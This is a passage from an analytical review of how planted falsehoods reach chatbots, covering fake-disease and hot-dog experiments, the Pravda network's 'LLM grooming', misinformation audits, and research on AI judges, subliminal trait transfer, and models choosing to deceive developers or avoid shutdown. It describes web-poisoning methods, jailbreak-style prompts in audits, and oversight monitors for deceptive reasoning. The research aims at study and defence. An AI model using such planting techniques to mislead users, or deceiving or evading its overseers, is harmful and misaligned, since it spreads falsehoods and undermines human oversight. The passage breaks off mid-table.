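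*Cureus* retracted the paper sixteen months after publication, once *Nature* had asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), mentions three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and says that the editors no longer trust the "accuracy or provenance" of the work. The researchers disagreed with the decision. It isn't clear how the reference got into their paper. They may have copied it from a search result without opening the preprint, or a chatbot may have supplied it, in which case the disease had gone from the web into a chatbot's answer and then back onto the web.

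### Does the text have to look professional?

Omar and colleagues tested 20 language models in a 2026 *Lancet Digital Health* study. As *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* summarises it, the models repeated and elaborated on false medical information more often when it looked like a clinical paper or a hospital discharge note than when it looked like a social media post. Omar told *Nature* that the rate goes up when a text is "written as a doctor writes". The finding is about how models handle text they are given, and doesn't show whether a search would find that text.

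A professional look helps a false claim succeed, but it isn't necessary. Copilot most likely relied on posts from a blogging site, and two false claims planted in 2026 succeeded even though their text was openly silly.

### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain heard from Lily Ray, a search marketing expert, that a single web page could change what chatbots tell people. He published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. He based the ranking on an invented South Dakota contest, where he claimed to have eaten seven and a half hot dogs. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours. No developer retrains and releases a model that fast, so the systems must have retrieved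 the claims from the web.

According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini copied Germain's page almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim. Hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, which left a data void that only Germain had filled. When Gizmodo tried the question later, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed for real information, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page. The companies had told Germain that they knew of the problem and were working on it. The answers may have changed because the companies fixed something, or because their systems started to find the BBC article in which Germain exposed his trick.

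Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she tested still named him. Germain suspects that his claim had an advantage because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated it, even though the BBC said it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can make it easier to find without making a chatbot less likely to repeat it. However, this is one journalist's guess about one attempt, and ChatGPT's later answer to Gizmodo suggests otherwise.

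Companies use the same method for profit, so the seller of the herbal extract would not need a new technique. Germain found that the makers of a brand of cannabis gummies got an AI system to describe their product as "free from side effects", and that reviews of another medical product were based on a fake study its maker had put online.

### A president dead of rabies

A Reddit group devoted to feeding AI systems false information began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One of its posts falsely announced that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after a bite from Vice President JD Vance, who had himself died two days earlier "aged 205". For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead got an AI summary saying he had died of rabies on that date.

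The evidence again suggests that DuckDuckGo's model retrieved the false claim rather than learning it in training, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the posts. The AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page dates the incident to 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death, and records that the answer cited a false news article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo blamed deliberate manipulation, and the answer has since disappeared.

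A single invented event can create a data void, even when it involves someone as widely written about as Trump. As with the invented fall in the S&P 500, the only pages that closely matched the question were the false ones. Plenty of other pages showed Trump alive and at work after 7 June, but the system failed to conclude from them that he hadn't died.

### What a planting can measure

In each of these cases, somebody knows for certain that the claim is false and knows roughly where it first appeared. Most chatbot tests lack this advantage, because the examiners have to compile an answer key and may get it wrong. These cases also involve the systems that the public uses, with their actual search engines and safeguards. They show that such systems have repeated planted falsehoods, sometimes within a day.

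Like the Googlebombs and Wikipedia hoaxes, these cases don't establish how often chatbots repeat planted falsehoods, and here mostly the failures go unreported. Notopoulos's failed attempt is a rare exception, and it probably became known only because she was competing with a famous success. A single quotation also doesn't show how consistently a chatbot repeats a claim, because one that repeats it in one answer out of fifty can supply the same quotation as one that repeats it every time. ChatGPT's two answers about bixonimania, given days apart, show how much a result can depend on when somebody asks.

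To measure how much publishing a falsehood affects chatbots' answers, an experimenter could invent 100 diseases, publish a page about each of 50 chosen at random, then ask several chatbots the same questions about all 100 many times. If the chatbots described 40 of the published diseases as real, but also 10 of the unpublished ones, publishing would have raised the rate from 20% to 80%. To find out which page an answer came from, the experimenter could give each page its own false detail, such as a different number of patients, and check which detail appeared in the answer. This is the same method as tracing "Wilhelm" or a misprinted reference. The experiment would also put 50 new false diseases on the web.

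### The cost of polluting the record

Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted physicians and patients to minimize harm, and an imaginary cause of pink eyelids is a fairly mild falsehood. But Banchhor and colleagues note that darkening around the eyes can be a sign of Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, so a patient who blamed her phone might put off a blood test she needed. The experiment also contributed to the retraction of a paper by three researchers, though they were responsible for checking what they cited.

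The best argument for running such tests is that people with worse motives can also plant falsehoods, and they won't disclose them afterwards. Osmanovic Thunström's disclosure led to many pages that call bixonimania a hoax, and these now compete with the original text. A company that planted a false claim would not publish a correction.

But the dates suggest that she could have made her main point with less pollution. Copilot had repeated the disease before the team posted either preprint. The preprints were a separate test of whether obviously fake research would get past filters and human readers, and the second one stayed up for 23 months. *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the notice that replaced it under its invented authors' names, cites "fabricated and non-authentic content". If the team had taken both preprints down in the summer of 2024, when the chatbots' answers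 were already on record, the disease might never have reached *Cureus*. Even prompt removal wouldn't delete the copies that crawlers had already made. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting text only in stored copies of web pages, as Graf and colleagues did, but then they can't test a commercial chatbot.

Germain's hot-dog experiment is easier to defend. He considered calling himself the best technology reporter but decided that might be unethical, so he looked for a sillier claim. He asked the real journalists in his ranking for permission to use their names, kept the false page on his own site and exposed it himself.

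The Reddit group took no such care, and it wrote about the death of a serving president. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company left the group alone because it is "clearly satire". That description fits the post, which mentions a 205-year-old vice president and which nobody would take for news. But the DuckDuckGo summary quoted by AdNews gave only a name, a date and a cause of death, so its readers were much less likely to recognize the satire.

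## Audits of deployed chatbots as fact-checkers

Germain's hot-dog page showed that chatbots can repeat a planted falsehood, but not how often they do. Researchers measure that with audits, in which they ask publicly used chatbots a fixed list of questions and code the answers, sorting them into categories such as "repeated the claim" and "rejected it". The best-known audits concern Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Two of these audits were run within weeks of each other, but chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers in one and a twentieth in the other.

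### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

The Pravda network began publishing in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned the company in 2025. The sites republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, which helps sanctioned outlets reach readers abroad.

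NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited chatbots on claims from a Moscow-based network of "news" sites. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network has about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The sites publish an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of the English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

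The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, proposed in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network was set up to flood large language models (LLMs) with pro-Kremlin content, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

The allegation about the Pravda network's motive is an inference. A network built to get round sanctions, or to impress its funders with volume, might also have few readers. Some Russian propagandists do want to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan runs his own fake news sites, and the Pravda network has merely spread some of his stories.

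"Grooming" can also refer to either training or retrieval. NewsGuard's report (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) begins with chatbots' "retrieved data" and later discusses training data, while the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents the finding as one about training data. The dates suggest retrieval in at least one case. A chatbot told NewsGuard that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its report two weeks later, on 6 March. As with Germain's page, the chatbot could only have found the article so soon by searching.

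### A third or a twentieth

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran the audit with the much lower figure on 22 April 2025.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the falsehood | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5%) |
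| Answers that linked to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |
| Questions published | some examples | all |

The audits differ much less in how often chatbots linked to the network than in how often they gave false answers, so differences in question wording and answer coding probably explain a good part of the gap in false answers.

A third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral. Another third assumed that the claim was true. Six of the ten chatbots, for example, answered "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" as though he had, although Trump's social network was never available in Ukraine. NewsGuard wrote the remaining third to elicit misinformation, and some of these prompts included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard defends this mixture in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that real users include people with an agenda and people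 who want to mass-produce propaganda.

That is a fair reason to test such prompts, but someone who asks a chatbot to write a false article isn't checking a fact. For a reader who wants a second opinion, the useful figure is the error rate on neutral questions, which the March report doesn't give separately. It could be well below a third. For example, if chatbots had complied with 60% of the malicious prompts, the error rate on the other two kinds together would have been 20%.

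NewsGuard also coded answers more strictly. It counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim, and they had told the chatbots to begin with yes or no. They accuse NewsGuard of confusing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation, but under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identified a claim as misinformation counted as a debunk. Answers with a weaker warning did count against the chatbot.

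Outsiders can't settle the matter by recounting, because NewsGuard published only examples and didn't say which chatbot gave which answer. It argues that naming the worst performers would distract from an industry-wide problem. It also warns that a later replication will give different results, as companies update their systems and corrections appear online. That makes the original questions and answers more valuable, since nobody can recreate them. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) advertises the company's datasets and services to AI companies.

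Neither audit measured how much the network itself adds to the errors, which would require a comparison with similar falsehoods that the network hadn't published. The closest comparison is NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), in which 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news in general 30.9% of the time. The network may have published some of those claims too, but the similar rates suggest that chatbots were bad at handling new falsehoods, whoever spread them.

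By May 2025, chatbots were failing to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, down from 51.8% in March. Both figures count answers in which the chatbot declined to respond. The figure of one third for March excludes those answers, so it isn't comparable with the May figure.

### Thirteen questions asked 416 times

Alyukov and colleagues asked each of the four chatbots every question eight times, four times from Manchester and four from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Repetition is useful for measuring consistency, but eight nearly identical answers provide little more information than one. Two of Gemini's runs disagreed about 17% of the time on whether a false claim was true, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots.

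Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If $n$ answers come in groups of $m$, and answers within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Here $n$ is 416 and $m$ is 8. All 34 links to the network came from five pairings of a question with a chatbot. Copilot linked to it in all eight answers to three questions and in four answers to another, and Grok did so in six answers to the question about the burned effigy. These counts give a $\rho$ of about 0.87, so for links to the network the 416 answers are worth about 58.

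For conclusions about other claims, the effective sample size is closer to 13, the number of questions. At least one chatbot linked to the network on five of them. Even if the questions had been a random sample of the network's claims, the true share of claims that would draw such a link could plausibly have been anywhere from 14% to 68%. But the researchers chose the questions to represent particular kinds of claim. NewsGuard's 450 answers have the same weakness, since they concern only 15 claims.

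### Manipulation or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, topics with little reliable text, explained the links better than manipulation did. They reasoned that successful grooming would make chatbots cite the Pravda network on a wide range of subjects. But none of the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced a link. Twenty links came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as one about 13 alleged Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and the other 14 came from NewsGuard's questions.

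This pattern doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The training experiments suggest that planted text has the most effect where little true text competes with it, and the same is probably true of retrieval. Successful manipulation would therefore also show up mainly on obscure questions. The chatbots could also search the web, so an absence of links is little evidence of what they had learned in training.

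The researchers tested their explanation by looking at links, but only four of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood used a Pravda link to do so, which leaves the origin of the other 17 open. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network, while Copilot linked to it 28 times but supported a falsehood only twice. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots made up the other 17, partly because several chatbots supported the same claims. But two chatbots can easily both guess "yes", so a shared "yes" is weak evidence of a common source, unlike a shared invention such as "Wilhelm".

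The paper says it can't entirely rule out a campaign aimed at specific questions and the voids around them. It calls this unlikely because the network translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles can fill voids without targeting them, because some of those articles will be the only pages on their subject.

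A manipulator can also create a data void by inventing an event, as with Trump's supposed death from rabies. Lawfare describes how false stories of purchases by President Zelensky, which used distinctive names such as the "My Legacy" superyacht, spread across fringe sites and into chatbots' answers. Even NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, has blamed voids, writing in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sources are often the only news AI models can find.

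The same false answer can be caused by both the network's pages and the lack of reliable articles. The pages contributed if removing them from the search results would change the answer, and the lack of reliable articles contributed if adding one would change it.

### What a published correction does

Two audits provide evidence about the effect of adding a reliable article. For the working paper *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, Morgan Wack and other researchers collected 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from known influence operations. The models rejected 81% of the fabrications, repeated 3% and left the user unsure about the rest. They rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the others.

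Some of that difference may not be due to the fact-checks. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which journalists also cover, and cruder fabrications may be easier both to debunk and to reject. In an exploratory analysis, though, models echoed the particular vocabulary of published corrections when these were early enough to be in their training data. This is some of the only audit evidence that training text, which was accurate in this case, influenced verdicts through a model's weights.

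Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its own articles about them. Several models gave misinformation both times. If corrections work mainly through training, we would expect this soon after publication, because the models would not yet have been trained on the articles. The result also means that a search tool doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or use a correction.

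### Chatbots against search engines

A chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with a search engine's, because people who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made this comparison with NewsGuard's help. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

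NPR, the American public broadcaster, checked whether each chatbot answer opened by correcting the falsehood, analysed it accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled. About three-quarters of the answers were debunks. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, an AI-drafted trade summary that she edited, reports 12 complete failures in 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%).

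Both standards were lenient. A results page passed if at least one relevant link anywhere on the page avoided repeating the falsehood uncritically. A muddled answer didn't count as a complete failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

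The search engines also included Russia's Yandex. If Yandex accounted for 10 of the 18 failures, the other three engines failed on 9% of their pages, close to the chatbots' rate. The test therefore supports starting with a chatbot rather than with Yandex, but it provides less evidence for choosing between a chatbot and Google.

AI summaries above the search results did worse than either. Most of the 62 summaries debunked the falsehood, but the summaries left it unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and were mostly wrong. People read these summaries without choosing to consult an AI system, and Google's users can't turn them off.

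Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. The first objection is fair if someone reads the results as error rates for ordinary use, but planted claims often concern rare questions, so a test of common ones would miss them. Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft. A second audit with the same questions would therefore give Bing a better score, even if it handled other false claims no better than before.

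### The language of the question

NPR asked its questions in English, and chatbots often do worse in other languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) covered seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, chatbots repeated a falsehood or gave no answer more than half the time.

Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises the largest audit of 2026, which was done by a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Over ten weeks around Latvia's October election, researchers put 54 questions in three languages to Claude, Gemini, Google's AI search and OpenAI's search service, and collected 18,263 answers. They checked whether each answer cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

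| Language of the question | Answers citing any such source | Answers citing a state-owned one |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4% | 1.4% |

These rates measure how often the chatbots cited such sources, not how often they were wrong, and the answers to checkable factual questions were mostly accurate. Claude, for instance, took a description of Latvia's electoral system from Russia's election commission. But only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most-used hostile state media identified those outlets as such.

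Only 1% of the chatbots' references to hostile sources were to the Pravda network. They far more often cited Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and other openly Russian institutions. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that the network is the main way Russian propaganda reaches chatbots, though it covers only one country's election.

Direct links somewhat understate the Pravda network's reach, because a chatbot that relies on another site's page citing Pravda won't show a Pravda link. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network* found that about 900 other sites had linked to the network's articles within a year, and just over 80% of the citations ISD reviewed treated the articles as credible. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia editors using the articles as sources. The network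 copies its material from state media, so blocking it would leave the original sources available.

The gap between languages may exist partly because a government has removed text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, notes that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where the law suppresses content that contradicts the official account. The model's developers filter Russian-language data on sensitive topics and exclude sanctioned sites, including the Pravda network. A state has a more powerful way to tilt the corpus than a company selling a herbal extract, because the company can add pages but can't outlaw criticism.

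The systems differed widely on the same questions, so the supply of text isn't the whole explanation. In Russian, 57.5% of Gemini's answers cited a hostile source, compared with 16.8% for OpenAI's search service. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik's Latvian site and the state news agency RIA Novosti, which suggests that somebody had changed its search or filtering.

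### How scoring affects the ranking

Estonia's benchmark, released in June 2026, ranks AI models by their resistance to Russian propaganda. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions in three languages, using neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. It scored each answer from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5. Anthropic's Claude models came first, and those of the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third.

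The judge was also a Claude model, Opus 4.5. Disinformation experts at Propastop had validated its scoring, but it may still favour answers that resemble its own. The benchmark also measures more than accuracy. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), it aims to find models that avoid taking positions on topics Russia uses in its strategic narratives. A model could therefore lose points for an opinion about history without stating a false fact.

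An audit's failure rate can depend heavily on the standard it uses. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but only about 36% contained a factual error. The other failures concerned slant or sources, which are harder to code consistently.

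Refusals are also hard to score. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to respond. A refusal doesn't help the reader, but it is much less harmful than a false confirmation. An audit that combines refusals and false confirmations into one figure can't be used to estimate how often a verifier approves false claims.

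### Known falsehoods

Most of these audits test chatbots only on false claims. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, the correct answer to all 13 questions was no, so a chatbot that always said no would have scored perfectly. The value of an approval also depends on how often a verifier approves true claims. If the example verifier approved only 30% of them instead of 95%, its likelihood ratio would fall from 19 to 6. Auditors could measure this rate with little extra work by including true claims that sound just as surprising as the false ones.

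The audits also seldom separate the effects of the model's weights from those of retrieval. NPR's narratives were at most about seven months old, so many were probably too recent for the models to have learned in training, and the test mainly measured search and judgement. Switching off the search tool would help, as with bixonimania, but any remaining error could come from the weights or from a guess. The examiner could then test a model whose training ended before the claim first appeared. If the older model makes the same error just as often, guessing is the likelier explanation.

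Auditors need an answer key, and this limit is the hardest to remove. NPR coded its answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks, so somebody had already investigated every falsehood in the test. Wack's figures give a sense of how much better this could make chatbots look, since models failed to reject 7% of the debunked fabrications and 24% of the others. Even the others came from operations that investigators had already documented. Nobody has exposed the claim about the herbal extract, so it wouldn't be on an auditor's list. By the time an auditor could add it, chatbots would probably be able to find a correction.

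## Studies of AI systems that judge other AI systems

Developers have far more answers to check than auditors do, and human experts are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a judge model to decide which answers are right, as in the Estonian propaganda benchmark, which used Claude as the judge.

Judge models are used to filter training data and monitor other models, as well as to grade tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic used one to filter about 10,000 training transcripts, keeping those in which the assistant resisted a temptation to act unethically. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes showing one model's written reasoning to a second model, which looks for signs of deception. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*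 that people find it harder to spot mistakes as models become more capable, and may therefore come to rely on AI judges.

A judge and the model it reviews have usually learned from much of the same web text, and often share more than that. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 and used GPT-4.1 to decide whether their advice was harmful, so the judge and the models it judged shared a base model. One model may also have labelled the other's training data. Perplexity's Decider, a judge built on Alibaba's Qwen, comes with training code that uses an OpenAI model to label some examples.

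Anthropic's filtering suggests that a judge can also share a weakness with the model whose output it reviews. Training on transcripts the judge had approved reduced misbehaviour in tests only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with a preference model, which scores answers during training, was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues think this was because the preference model, like Claude itself, was an unreliable guide to appropriate behaviour in such situations.

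### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To measure how much more they agree than that, Goel and colleagues defined chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, for multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models choose the same option:

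$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$D$ is the set of questions, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If every question has $m$ options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, then

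$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

Suppose that two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. By chance they would agree on 49 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they are both right on 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 15 of the 20 that they both get wrong, they agree on 75, and CAPA is 0.23/0.48, or about 0.48. If their wrong answers always differed, CAPA would still be 0.17, because they would be failing on the same questions. Hard questions could raise CAPA even if the models' errors had no common source, but Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

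Nine judge models then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The CAPA scores and the models' real accuracy came from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One Qwen judge with 72 billion weights marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

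Across all the judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After adjustment for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if that judge makes mistakes similar to the model's.

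Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, grouping them by accuracy and comparing each only with models from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike. This could be because developers increasingly train on the same text, but the study didn't establish the cause. To show that similarity itself biases judges, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

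### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. But accurate models also made similar mistakes when they shared neither. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

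Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because test writers make some wrong options more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because researchers would count two models' correct answers as a shared mistake. This would affect the best models most, because they make the fewest real mistakes. The rise in shared errors with accuracy may therefore be partly an artefact of the tests, though errors in the key can't explain why models from the same company share mistakes more often than other models do.

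The study then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In an invented example that shows why, the judge is right on 80% of four-option questions. When it and the other model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, which is the rate on Helm.

| Share of questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
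|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 76% |
| Only the judge right | 25% | 4% |
| Only the model right | 5% | 14% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9% | 3.6% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6% | 2.4% |
| Model's true accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 79.6% |

The judge accepts the weaker model's answer if it matches the judge's own, so it approves 92% of that model's right answers and 22.5% of its wrong ones. This gives an approval a likelihood ratio of 4.1, meaning that a right answer is 4.1 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. If the judge and the weaker model gave the same wrong answer no more often than chance, the ratio would be 7.3. The stronger model loses points because the judge marks it down whenever that model is right and the judge is wrong.

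### Two kinds of judge

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a judge with a different design would make different mistakes. They compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges applied written criteria to essays, chemistry answers, medical advice and conversations that people had already marked. Each judge received the same 5,003 item-criterion pairs.

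From each of seven sets of material with graded scales, the researchers took the 12 wrong verdicts about which Jev was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, and they matched the Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be 50.3% and 47.9%. This baseline is stricter than random choice. It uses how often each language model gave that wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and correct mark, which accounts for judges that are simply harsh.

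Combining judges therefore helped little. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and passed the rest to one of the language models. Even with the best possible cut-off, this system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Panels of several judges never did significantly better than their most accurate member. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

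Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on material marked by several people, 62 were on items where those people disagreed. All the judges may also have applied the criteria too literally, or without marking conventions that the human markers knew. Shared training text is another possible cause, but the makers of Jev and the three language models don't disclose their training data.

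The Decider was an exception on essays by language learners. It matched the human mark on 47% to 51% of verdicts, depending on the wording of the question, compared with 13% to 30% for the other judges. Nobody has explained this result, but it shows that judges don't always fail together.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Training data written by another model can also pass on traits that nobody would find by reading it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

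1. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it often named the owl.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions given to the student model. One Qwen student named the wolf in 9% of answers before training. After training, it named the wolf in 50% of answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when it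 had no instructions.

Feng and colleagues found the same difference between LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and full training. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. But full training also passed on the preference when they used far more lists, so the effect isn't confined to LoRA.

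A teacher model passes a trait to a student much more readily when they share a base model, though transfer can occur without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students under different settings and counted those that chose the teacher's favored animal more often than every comparison student, none of which had learned from a biased teacher. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and the typical rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models had different starting weights and a different order of training text, 19% passed, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer to traces in the text that depend on how a particular model represents the trait.

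A model can pass on a preference by selecting training data, without writing any of it. In a method that Feng and colleagues call logit-linear selection, a model with a hidden instruction chooses which existing pairs of better and worse answers to keep. A student model trained on those pairs can pick up the preference. This method is the closest experimental parallel so far to Thompson's compiler.

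In these experiments, teacher models mostly passed on preferences, such as a preference for a particular animal. None of the experiments tested whether a student later approved its teacher's mistakes. The results still give developers a reason to check which model wrote or selected a judge's training data, because reading the data may not reveal the judge's connection to that model.

### What models read about AI

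Judge models are AI systems too, and the web contains a lot of text about how AI systems behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this text affects models' behaviour. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They then gave each model situations in which an AI could do things such as deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action.

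| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered in the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
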